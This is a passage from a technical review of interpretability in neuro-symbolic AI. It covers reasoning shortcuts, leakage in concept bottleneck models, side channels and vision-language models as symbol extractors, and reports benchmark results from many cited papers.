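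The symbol score is an average of F1 scores that weights rare symbols as heavily as common ones, and F1 does not count correct reports that something is absent. A score of 39.4 therefore does not mean that 61 percent of the explanations were false. For example, a module that never reports a rare kind of obstacle scores 0 on that symbol, even though it is right about it on nearly every image.

The labels used for scoring also contain errors. In many images of streets where a left turn is allowed, the symbols that would justify the turn are marked as absent. Training the module directly on the symbol labels raised its score only to about 60. Roughly 20 points of the shortfall therefore come from training on outputs alone, and the rest from difficult images and poor labels.

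Computer-generated scenes avoid the labelling problem because the labels come directly from the software that draws the scene. rsbench includes a computer-generated version of the driving task with the same symbols and rules. On this version, DeepProbLog scored 80 for outputs and 49 for symbols, and Logic Tensor Networks scored 82 and 46, so bad labels alone do not explain the gap.

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, deal with the labels differently. They reduce BDD-OIA to six symbols that they have audited and a single choice between stopping and going forward, which a fixed rule determines. They base their main score on the module's own readings of the symbols. Once a system has decided to stop, its rule layer can work backwards to the most probable symbols that would justify stopping. Those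 symbols may be more accurate than the module's readings because the decision helped to choose them, so scoring them could give the module credit for symbols it failed to recognise.

### What happens when the rules change

The driving tests above used the same rules for training and testing. Bortolotti and colleagues also tried the ambulance case with their computer-generated scenes, allowing the vehicle to cross red lights in an emergency. As the theory predicts, output scores fell, from 80 to 62 for DeepProbLog and from 82 to 72 for Logic Tensor Networks.

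It is less clear how much of the drop comes from wrong symbols. A concept bottleneck model trained with some symbol labels also lost 15 points. Networks that map images directly to actions give no clear comparison either, because one trained on the scenes fell from 93 to 47, while one built on pretrained image features fell only from 90 to 81. The test did not include a system with fully correct symbols and the same rule layer, which would be needed to separate the effect of wrong symbols from that of unfamiliar scenes. Still, hybrid systems are supposed to make it easy to change the rules while keeping the symbols, and this worked poorly here.

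### Are correct symbols enough?

In the AAAI symposium paper *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) studied the opposite problem of whether a system that reads its symbols correctly will also reason correctly. They compared two versions of Logic Tensor Networks on pictures of logic puzzles. One goes from the picture to the solution in a single step. The other refines its answer over several steps, and its training rewards progress at each step. Both read about 95 percent of the training digits correctly.

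The researchers then tested both versions on puzzles that needed longer chains of reasoning than those in training. The single-step version solved 4 percent and the multi-step version 36 percent. On puzzles with new arithmetic rules, they solved 22 and 52 percent, respectively. The two versions had learned to read digits about equally well, so most of the difference probably came from how they reasoned.

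Shahid and Rothe also trained a multi-step version on correct symbols instead of pictures. It scored 0.45 for satisfying the rules of the puzzles, while the version trained on pictures scored 0.76. They suggest that learning from uncertain readings makes the reasoning more robust, but they did not test this explanation. The result shows that correct symbols do not guarantee correct reasoning when a system has to learn how to reason. This does not apply to a system like DeepProbLog with complete written rules, where correct symbols always lead to the output that the rules prescribe.

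Another of their tests is closer to a reasoning shortcut. Both versions were trained on puzzles with low digits as clues, then tested on puzzles with clues from 5 to 9. They named almost none of these clues correctly, yet the multi-step version solved 31 of 50 puzzles, against 4 for the single-step version. According to Shahid and Rothe, it could do this because its learned rules compare the network's internal representations of the digits, not their names. A 7 and an 8 have different representations even if both are misnamed, so the system can still apply the rule that two cells must differ. Reading the names would therefore not show how the system solved the puzzles.

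### Limits of the evidence

Researchers chose most of these tasks because they allow shortcuts. MNIST-EvenOdd leaves out 84 of the 100 digit pairs, and the same methods had no shortcuts when they were given all the pairs and processed each digit separately. The results therefore show that the gap between outputs and symbols can be very large, but not how large it is in a typical application. BDD-OIA is the only task here with photographs of real streets. It is also the only rsbench task whose shortcuts the collection's software cannot count, because it does not meet the necessary assumptions. This makes it hard to compare the theory with the most realistic data.

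The experiments also scored symbols rather than explanations. An explanation of "stop" may cite only one of the 21 driving symbols, and an average over all 21 does not show how often that one was right. The share of decisions whose explanation cites something absent from the image would be more informative. The researchers also did not show the explanations to people, so it is unknown how many of the false ones a user who could see the image would have caught.

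Despite these problems, the systems can still do well at the tasks they were trained on. DeepProbLog's actions on BDD-OIA always followed the traffic rules as applied to its own symbols, and its output score was slightly higher without symbol labels than with them (71.4 against 68.2).

After SATNet scored 0 percent, Topan and colleagues showed that a different training procedure can learn the digits, but the broader finding still holds. In an overview updated in August 2026, Marconato and colleagues write that finding effective remedies without extensive labelling remains an open problem.

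No one knows how often shortcuts occur in deployed systems, and operators who train on outputs alone may have no symbol labels to check against.

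## Symbols trained on human labels

Training on outputs alone can leave it unclear what the symbols mean, and the obvious remedy is to label the symbols too. If people mark every red light and every pedestrian in the training images, training penalizes a network that confuses the two, even though the car would have stopped either way. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this approach its standard modern form. A concept bottleneck model first predicts symbols that people have named and labelled, then computes its output from those predictions alone.

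### Two stages and three ways to train them

Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten symbols that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other identified 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no symbols for features such as wing colour and beak shape. In the bird model, the second stage was a single layer of weights, which people can read as a list of how much each symbol counts towards identifying each species. In the X-ray model, the second stage was a small neural network, so only the symbols were readable.

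There are three ways to train the two stages:

- In independent training, the perception module learns from images and symbol labels, and the second stage learns from the symbol labels and the correct outputs.
- In sequential training, the perception module learns first, and the second stage then learns from its predictions.
- In joint training, both stages learn at once from a combined loss.

The combined loss is

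output loss + λ × symbol loss,

where λ (lambda) sets how much the symbols matter. Suppose a change in the network's weights would lower the output loss by 0.05 but raise the symbol loss by 1. With λ = 1 the total rises by 0.95, so training avoids the change. With λ = 0.01 the total falls by 0.04, and training accepts worse symbols in return for slightly better outputs. At λ = 0 the labels have no effect.

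Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, sum up the trade-offs between joint, independent and sequential training. Joint training often gives the most accurate outputs, but the symbols can drift from their intended meanings. Independent training keeps the symbols closest to the labels, but the second stage learns from perfect symbols and then has to use imperfect ones. Sequential training is a compromise between the two.

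The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy in the original tests. On the X-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model misidentified 20 percent of photographs, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network and 24 percent for the other two versions. About 3 percent of the bird symbols were wrong, or three or four per photograph.

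### Correcting a symbol by hand

Because the symbols are named, people can correct them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the X-ray, she can change that value and let the second stage recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted symbols with their labels. Correcting two of the ten symbols reduced the typical error on the X-rays from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also improved substantially, but this required correcting several groups of symbols.

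This is good evidence that a named interface is useful in practice, and an ordinary network has nothing comparable to correct. However, no radiologist or birdwatcher took part. The simulated expert never made a mistake, so the researchers call the bird results optimistic.

Correcting a model's symbols can also make its output less accurate. When Koh and colleagues trained the joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing its predicted symbols with the true ones slightly increased its error. The second stage must therefore have been using something in the predictions besides the symbols' true values.

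### Extra information in a correct symbol

A symbol's numerical value can carry information about the input beyond the meaning of the symbol's name, which researchers call leakage. This can happen even if every symbol is correct.

Suppose a model has to tell crows from blackbirds, and its only symbol is black_wing. Both birds have black wings, so the symbol should be useless. But the perception module gives every crow a value of 0.95 and every blackbird 0.80, perhaps because the blackbirds' wings look browner in sunlight. The second stage multiplies the value by 20, subtracts 17.5, and outputs "crow" if the result is positive.

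| Bird | black_wing | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.95 | 20 × 0.95 − 17.5 = 1.5 | crow |
| Blackbird | 0.80 | 20 × 0.80 − 17.5 = −1.5 | blackbird |
| Blackbird, symbol set to 1 by hand | 1.00 | 20 × 1.00 − 17.5 = 2.5 | crow |

A test of the symbol would find no errors, because both values are above 0.5 and both wings are black. The outputs are right too. But anyone who reads the weight of 20 will wrongly conclude that black wings are strong evidence for a crow. The model relies on the gap between 0.95 and 0.80, which has no name. In the last row, a birdwatcher confirms that the blackbird's wing is black, and this true correction produces a wrong output.

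In a reasoning shortcut, the symbol is wrong, so someone can see the mistake by comparing it with the image. Comparing black_wing with the photographs doesn't expose the leak, because the symbol is true of every bird. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in this example, but a false red_light is still false after it is rounded from 0.9 to 1.

Leakage is mainly a problem when the second stage learns from the symbols' values, as in sequential and joint training. The driving rule was written in advance, so training cannot make it treat 0.95 and 0.80 as codes for different things. Hybrids with fixed rules are therefore more exposed to shortcuts, while concept bottleneck models with good labels are more exposed to leakage.

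### The first signs of leakage

Two papers in 2021 showed how much information a symbol can carry. In one of them, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with only one of the ten symbols. A model given only that symbol's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the symbol. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the symbol from the X-ray, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. This was close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten symbols, so a single value carried most of the model's information about the knee.

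This effect did not appear with sequential or independent training, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that only independent training might deliver what concept bottleneck models promise. It seemed plausible that training a module without reference to the final task would not reward it for encoding extra information.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage does not require joint training. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and trained a perception module on two symbols, "is 4" and "is 5". Both symbols are false for every remaining digit, so their true values can't help determine whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a second stage that received only the module's values for these symbols answered that question correctly 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

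The values leak information because they depend on how far an image lies from a boundary, such as the one between 4s and everything else. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the value for "is 4" can help tell 9s from 0s even though neither is a 4. Ordinary training produces this information as a by-product, and a later stage can learn to use it.

The problem is worse when the model lacks symbols it needs. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the output depended on three unrelated yes-or-no facts, but the model had symbols for only two. Someone who knew the true values of those two could score 0.875, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so it must have encoded information about the third fact in the other two symbols.

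Rounding the symbols' values seems the simplest way to prevent leakage, but it is not a complete fix. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested it on two datasets whose symbols were designed to carry no information about the output. Accuracy was high with unrounded values and close to 50 percent with rounded ones, which confirms that the high accuracy came from leakage. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no symbols, defined by random cuts through the space of possible images, can together reveal a surprising amount about an image.

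### Measuring what leaks

Accuracy scores miss leakage, so researchers needed another measure. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their main score for a symbol is

(information that the predicted value gives about the output − information that the true label gives) ÷ total uncertainty about the output.

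A negative result counts as zero. In the crow example, with equal numbers of both birds, the true label gives no information because it is the same every time. The predicted value determines the species, so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score similarly measures how much extra information the symbols carry about one another.

A comparison by Parisini and colleagues shows why such scores are needed. They trained two models on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both models got practically every symbol and output right. When they replaced all the symbols with their true values, the first model did as well as the true symbols allow, but the second fell 67 percentage points short of that.

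Poor results after corrections therefore prove leakage, though leakage can also be present when results are good. The new scores track the effect of corrections fairly well, with correlations between the main score and the damage ranging from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets.

The scores also helped identify causes of leakage. Raising λ reduces leakage, but not to zero, and very high values harm the outputs. Removing symbols the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a second stage too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Designers often choose a simple second stage, such as a single layer of weights, because people can read it. But if the true relationship between symbols and output is more complicated, training can encode the extra complexity in the symbols' values. A more readable second stage can therefore make the symbols less trustworthy.

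### What repairs cost

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the models' design. Training requires the symbol to be recoverable from its assigned part of the network, but that part can also contain other information, and in principle it could encode the entire image. A real bottleneck would need to limit the information that passes through it.

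They add one by training the model to predict each internal value from the true label. Any part of the value that the label cannot predict raises the loss. In the crow example, the loss would penalize both 0.95 and 0.80, because both birds have the same label and that label can predict only one number.

The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with the strictest version of this repair. The chosen symbols leave out some relevant facts. "Hidden information" is the share of uncertainty about those facts that the model's internal values remove, beyond what the true symbols reveal.

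| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object shapes (MPI3D) | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Object shapes (Shapes3D) | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Bird species | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

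In the first two rows, the chosen symbols carry little information about an object's shape, so the near-perfect accuracy of the ordinary models came almost entirely from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy should not count against the repair. They are right where explanation is the goal, because when a model correctly names a shape from symbols that can't determine it, those symbols are a false explanation of its answer. The results on photographs are less encouraging, since the strict version lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy and still left much of the hidden information in place (most of it on CIFAR-10).

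Other repairs change the architecture. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that take their symbol values from a pretrained vision-language model instead of human labels. Many of these models use one layer of weights to map image features to symbols and another to map symbols to the output. Two such layers are mathematically equivalent to one, so training can produce a classifier that doesn't depend on the symbols. When random strings of letters replaced the symbol names, these models still classified over 85 percent of images correctly on a 100-class task.

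Inserting a non-linear step between the image features and the symbols prevents this collapse. With that step in place, accuracy with meaningless names fell by about 25 points, as it should if the model depends on its symbols. With sensible names, the repaired model reached 82.3 percent, or 85.5 percent when it was also trained to imitate a classifier without a bottleneck. That classifier reached 91.3 percent. Tapli and colleagues say their final model still needs to be tested for leakage.

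In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) split the bottleneck into a tree. Each branching point uses only a few symbols, so a model distinguishing cat breeds has less opportunity to exploit a vehicle symbol such as "doors". They report the same accuracy as a single large bottleneck, with substantially less leakage.

### Side channels

Some designers let the extra information through openly by adding a side channel, a second path from the image to the output that bypasses the named symbols. This may be a few unnamed numbers that the second stage receives along with the symbols. Koh and colleagues had suggested a side channel for tasks with missing symbols, but warned that people could then no longer cleanly correct a single symbol, because the side channel might carry the same information.

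Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish two senses in which a model can be readable. The function that produces the output may be readable, or the inputs to that function may be. Suppose the second stage is a simple list of weights, but one unnamed number in the side channel already encodes the answer. A reader can see from the weights that this number determines the output, but not why the model gave that answer. In the opposite case, a neural network receives only correctly named symbols, so its inputs are readable but the way it combines them is not.

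Debot and Marra measured reliance on the side channel by replacing its contents with a value that does not depend on the image and counting how often the output stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy did poorly on this test, even on a digit-adding task where the named symbols were sufficient. Penalizing changed outputs reduced this reliance. In a model that judges whether a face in a photograph looks young, the penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed numbers to symbols such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent.

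Removing the side channel reduced accuracy much more on digit sums when the second stage was a simple weighted list. Such models were either accurate or free of the side channel, but not both, because a list of weights cannot express every sum. Similarly, a weighted list can't compute XOR, which is whether two bits differ, unless the side channel supplies "first bit only" and "second bit only" as ready-made inputs, in which case the side channel does part of the reasoning as well as part of the perception.

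Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage is not always a defect, because real sets of symbols are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles but lacks a symbol for scales will do badly unless information about scales gets through another way. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and he proposes training models to give good outputs when people have set all the symbols.

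That is a reasonable goal for a tool that experts correct as they work, but it helps less with explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete symbols, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But if the second stage receives only yes-or-no symbols and uses a readable function, those symbols fully determine the output. Such a model may be wrong about more reptiles than one with benign leakage, but a reader can see exactly why, whereas the leaky model's trace omits some of the reasons for its predictions.

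### What labels cannot do

Labeling 112 symbols for each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes 1.3 million labels. Koh and colleagues note that richer labels can reduce the number of images a model needs. On the X-rays, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. The extra labels are worth collecting if a doctor is already looking at each image, but less so for millions of dashcam frames.

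A few labels may not rule out every wrong assignment. The driving rule allows 26 possible shortcuts. If people fully label some images that show only a red light, that combination is fixed, but the model can still assign streets with only a pedestrian, and streets with both, to any of the three "stop" combinations. This leaves 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 shortcuts. Labelling a second combination leaves 2, and labelling all three leaves none. The 21 symbols of the full driving dataset have over two million possible combinations, far more than its 16,000 training images could cover.

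This is a worst case, since a network that has seen pedestrians labelled on many kinds of street will probably recognise them on others. If people label only pedestrians, but on every kind of street, the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3. The remaining shortcuts get red lights wrong when a pedestrian is present, but none of them would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian.

Finally, a label specifies the right answer but not how the network finds it. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels, by majority vote, because the original labels were unreliable. A crow whose wing is hidden behind a branch is therefore still labelled black-winged in training. A perception module can do well on such labels by recognising the species first and then reporting its usual features. The explanation "black wing, therefore crow" would then reverse the order of the network's steps,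 even though the symbol is correct.

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a value, to look for signs of where the module gets its symbols. When the models correctly predicted a bird's wing pattern, the maps highlighted the entire bird. This happened even with independent training, which had avoided leakage in their other test. They caution that existing saliency methods may not suit these models, so the maps are only weak evidence. Even a reliable map would not show what the network did with the highlighted pixels.

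## Pretrained vision-language models as the source of symbols

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers now get their symbols from a vision-language model, a large neural network trained on images paired with text, such as captioned photographs. The model has already learned to connect the words "red light" with pictures of red lights. An engineer prompts it to identify which symbols apply to an image and passes the output to a program or a set of rules.

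With a pretrained vision-language model, a symbol's name helps determine what the symbol refers to, because the model receives the name as part of the question. If an engineer renamed red_light to G1, nobody could expect the model to find a G1 in an image. The same change made before training DeepProbLog would not affect what the system learned, because there the name only helps readers know what to expect.

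### Labels, retrieved phrases and prompts

Some systems keep the concept bottleneck model but use a pretrained vision-language model instead of people to label the images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. One uses CLIP, a model that turns both images and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers). The closer the directions of the two vectors, the higher the label. Another uses Grounding DINO, which draws a box around whatever in the image matches a phrase. A third uses LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about pictures, to determine whether each symbol is present. In most of these systems, a smaller network then learns to reproduce the labels, and a final layer learns to compute the output from that network's values.

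Other systems need no training at all. In Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, the vocabulary is a bank of about five million noun phrases from image captions. For each photograph, the system retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose CLIP vectors lie closest to the image's vector. It then looks for a small selection of them that adds up to nearly the same vector, by choosing weights w that minimise

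‖v − Fw‖² + λ‖w‖₁,

where v is the image's vector and F holds the vectors of the phrases. The first term measures how badly the weighted phrases reproduce the image's vector, and the second keeps most of the weights at zero. The output is the class name whose vector is closest to the weighted sum.

A phrase therefore enters the explanation because it helps to rebuild a vector, not necessarily because it is true of the image. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, the phrases included "white wheaten dog", "modern sofa" and, with a negative weight, "maltese dog terrier". A reader can check the photograph for a sofa, but it is harder to say what the negative weight means about the dog. On bird photographs with 312 human-labelled features, the system got 60.5 percent of the symbols right, compared with 71.6 percent for a model trained on the human labels. Across 12 datasets, it named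 the contents of images with an average accuracy of 54.3 percent, slightly above the 53.7 percent for CLIP without any phrases. Similar accuracy is expected because the phrases are chosen to imitate CLIP's vector, so it is weak evidence that they describe the images correctly. Yamaguchi and colleagues also scored the phrases with SigLIP, another vision-language model, but an error common to both models would not lower that score.

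In the form closest to the driving system, a large model is prompted to list the symbols, such as the colour, shape, size and material of each object in a scene, and an ordinary program works out the answer from the list. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) call this neuro-symbolic prompting in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. No part of this system is trained on the outputs, so training cannot produce reasoning shortcuts or teach a second stage to exploit leakage. Concept models with machine-made labels can still leak.

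### Why broad training should help

A network trained on one rule can use only that rule to distinguish its symbols. The driving rule allows 26 shortcuts. Suppose the same perception module also had to produce correct decisions for the ambulance, which stops only for pedestrians. On a street with only a red light, the car must stop and the ambulance must go, and only one assignment of symbols produces both decisions. The module can still map streets with a pedestrian, with or without a red light, to either of the two assignments in which pedestrian is true. This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps, of which 3 are shortcuts, so the additional task removes 23 of the original 26.

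Marconato and colleagues argue in their overview that captions work somewhat like a vast number of additional tasks. A network that used the symbol "red light" to mean pedestrians would do badly at matching "a woman crossing at a green light" to the right photograph. They expect pretraining to act like symbol supervision and multi-task learning combined, and think it quite likely that a model has to separate elementary properties such as colour and shape to match so many images with their captions. They do not prove this, and the identifiability theorems for hybrid systems do not cover models trained this way.

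Stein and colleagues tested the idea by comparing prompted models with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train a perception module through a program. The best trained system was ahead by 11 percentage points on sums of five handwritten digits, by 25 on handwritten formulas and by 31 on identifying plants from their leaves. The best prompted system was ahead by 15 points on CLEVR, a set of questions about scenes of simple objects. Larger prompted models generally did better against the trained systems. Noise too slight to make the images hard to see lowered the trained systems' scores by 21 points in one comparison and 11 in another, while the prompted systems' scores fell by 6 points each time.

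The largest models in these tests included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old. If the trend with size has continued, current models would have closed more of the gap on digits and formulas. This inference does not extend to the leaf task, because some of its symbols are hard to see in the photographs.

### The rubber cylinder

Stein and colleagues also argue that a wrong symbol is easy to find. One CLEVR question asks for the material of a green cylinder that is the same size as a yellow metal cube. The right answer is metal, but the prompted system answered "rubber". Its list of symbols showed that Gemini had recorded the cylinder as rubber. The program had then processed that record correctly. If Gemini had answered the question directly, there would have been no list to inspect. It could have written out its reasoning, but Stein and colleagues point out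 that nothing guarantees that written reasoning matches how a model actually reached its answer.

This helps anyone repairing the system. However, the researchers already knew the answer was wrong when they went looking for the cause. They also say the cylinder's material is hard to tell from the picture. A user who had only the picture and the trace "the cylinder is rubber, therefore rubber" might well look at the cylinder and agree. The trace narrows the search to one symbol, but the user still needs an independent way to check the cylinder's material.

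### Good outputs from poor labels

Debole and colleagues compared the labels that these models produce with existing human labels on three datasets. On bird photographs, an average of 97 percent of the features that Grounding DINO reported were present, and it found 90 percent of the features that were present. On celebrity faces, the best model was LLaVA-Phi3, with 69 and 67 percent. The worst results were on computer-generated pictures of plain coloured shapes, where CLIP scored 32 and 30 percent and LLaVA-Phi3 scored 13 percent on both measures. The models had probably learned what red or a sphere looks like, but Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial style of the pictures was too unlike the training images.

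They then trained concept bottleneck models on the labels. The table compares a model trained on human labels with one trained on CLIP's similarity values. The output score is an F1 score from 0 to 1. The symbol score measures how reliably images with a feature get higher values for its symbol than images without it.

| Task | Output, human labels | Output, CLIP labels | Symbols, human labels | Symbols, CLIP labels |
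|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a red pill-shaped object? | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Is the celebrity a man or a woman? | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Which of 200 bird species is it? | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which model had the better symbols, and on the faces would have picked the model with the worse ones. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly reports a necktie and uses that report to classify a face correctly as a man's.

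The symbol scores need some caution. Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, but oddly, many are well below 0.5, the usual score for guessing. The gap between the columns is more informative than any single value. Better labels did lead to better symbols. The bird model trained on Grounding DINO's labels had a symbol score of 0.79, though its output score fell to 0.60.

On the faces, leakage explains part of the good results. Debole and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.41 for the model trained on human labels, 0.53 for the one trained on CLIP's values, 0.92 for the one that used Grounding DINO, and 0.99 for the one that used LLaVA-Phi3. On the birds, it was 0.02 or less for all the models with machine-made labels. Marra and colleagues warn more generally that such concept models can inherit mismatches in meaning from the pretrained model along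 with its useful knowledge.

These labellers were small even for 2025. Debole and colleagues note that larger models might label better, but that designers of concept models tend to avoid them because of the cost. The percentages are therefore not estimates of current models' error rates. The finding that outputs are weak evidence about the quality of symbols is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns what the second stage can do with bad symbols, which a better labeller does not change.

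### Symbol hallucinations

Stein and colleagues use the term "symbol hallucination" for a symbol that does not appear to be present in the input but leads the program to the right output. The term covers both reasoning shortcuts and cases where the program itself is flawed, so that only a wrong symbol produces the right output. In their experiments, the problem appeared in the trained systems. They took the questions that Scallop answered correctly and the Gemini-based system answered wrongly, then checked Scallop's symbols. The symbols were right in only 14 percent of these cases on CLEVR and 16 percent on the leaves, so Scallop's advantage on those questions came mostly from wrong symbols. However, these were cases on which the two systems disagreed, and Scallop's symbols may have been much better elsewhere.

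Participants in an online study judged the leaf descriptions by what they saw in the photographs. They rejected about 59 percent of Scallop's descriptions of leaf edges and 60 percent of its descriptions of leaf shapes, but they did not agree very well with one another, and on texture they agreed hardly more often than chance. One folded leaf looked oblong in its photograph, although leaves of its species are elliptical. The program named the wrong plant when given Gemini's "oblong" and the right one when given Scallop's "elliptical". The correct symbol depends on whether the reader takes it to describe the leaf in the picture or the species, and the program's rules evidently refer to the species. A vision-language model is likely to use a word in its ordinary sense, while a rule written by specialists may require a different one.

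Prompted systems can also give accurate answers with poorly grounded symbols. Marconato and colleagues report that a 2025 paper by Stein and others found such symbol hallucinations in models asked to produce the symbols and the program together. Marconato and colleagues regard this as the prompting counterpart of a reasoning shortcut, though with a different cause, since no fixed rules create the ambiguity. It could happen if a model first recognised a maple, then listed "lobed leaf" and wrote the rule "lobed, therefore maple", whether or not the lobes were visible. The trace would be readable and the answer right, but the model would not have used the trace to reach the answer. Having a person write the rules prevents this, but requires the work that prompting was supposed to save.

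### What current models can see

A simpler worry is that the large model may fail to recognize the visual concepts it is asked about. Marconato and colleagues cite *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024) as evidence that such models can miss basic ones. A Bongard problem shows two groups of simple drawings, and the solver has to find what distinguishes them. Scores vary widely between problems. All eight scores the paper lists for problem 95 are 100 percent. For problem 41 they range from 50 to 67 percent, and guessing which group each drawing belongs to would be right about half the time.

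Models have improved a great deal since then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and these five models' average fell to about 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

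Occasional, unrelated mistakes would produce most of that drop. A model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four questions in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The five models also got at least one answer right in every family, so there was no kind of question they always failed. This pattern differs from a reasoning shortcut, because these models seem to have roughly the right meanings and sometimes misread the picture. An occasional misreading makes one explanation false, while a wrong meaning makes a whole class of explanations false but is easier to find, because a handful of labelled images would expose it.

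Harder tests show where misreadings are common. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes only questions that three people answered correctly, and leaves out those that models had mastered. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6 percent of the remaining 2,876 questions within three tries. It solved 65.4 percent of the colour questions but only 27.5 percent of the counting questions. Because the questions were selected this way, these figures do not measure how often the model errs on ordinary images. Progress has been fast, however, as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 37.2 percent of the colour questions and 10.7 percent of the counting questions. A rule such as "at most four people may enter the lift" is harder for perception than "stop if there is a pedestrian" because it requires counting.

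Two other tests from November 2026 separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models interactive visual puzzles and traced 57.1 percent of leading models' failures to misreading the screenshot, most often by misjudging depth. The models did not reliably correct themselves after seeing the results of their actions. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) presented the same game boards once as text and once as images, and attributed the loss in accuracy on images to vision. If a model gets both the outcome and the starting position wrong, it has probably applied the rule to a board it misread. Engineers could test a hybrid system similarly, by running its rules once on the predicted symbols and once on the true ones.

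### Larger module, same two lines of rules

Replacing a small network with a vision-language model makes the part of the computation that nobody can follow far larger and leaves the rule layer unchanged. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) combines logic programs with a vision-language model called BLIP. It describes the programs as naturally interpretable, but calls BLIP "difficult to interpret" and says that it is hard to make strong claims about how BLIP will behave in future.

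Many of the strongest models are also available only through a company's interface. An engineer who trains a small digit classifier has its weights and knows every image used to train it. Someone who rents a vision-language model usually has neither the weights nor the training images, and so cannot easily tell which streets differ from those in the training data. If the company updates the model, earlier test results may no longer apply. Opacity has grown, in the sense that a person cannot follow the steps that matter.

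The other complaint about hybrid systems, that their symbols may be wrong, is now weaker for everyday things. If a large model has never trained on "stop" and "go", nothing in its training favors merging pedestrians with red lights, and the best models now answer most simple questions about pictures correctly. Engineers can also test the symbols further than before, by asking the same model whether the red object is a brake light or a shop sign, or by having a detector such as Grounding DINO draw a box that a person can check at a glance.

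This is probably a good tradeoff for a passenger. The trace "red light, therefore stop" is more likely to be true than one from a system that learned its symbols from decisions alone, and the passenger could not have understood the smaller network either. But an investigator who wants to know why the model detected a red light in a particular image is worse off.

There is less reason to trust a pretrained vision-language model's use of specialist terms than its use of common ones, because captions mention finely toothed leaf edges or narrowed joint spaces far less often than red lights. Non-specialist readers are also less able to notice a mistake. Engineers therefore still need experts to label at least enough images to test specialist symbols, even if they no longer need expert labels for training.

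## Ways to constrain, check and explain the perception step

Labelling every symbol in every image is the most direct way to get the symbols right, but few projects have the resources to do it. Researchers have therefore looked for less demanding ways to limit what a symbol can mean, identify which symbols are in doubt, and learn how the network arrives at its symbols.

### More tasks for the same symbols

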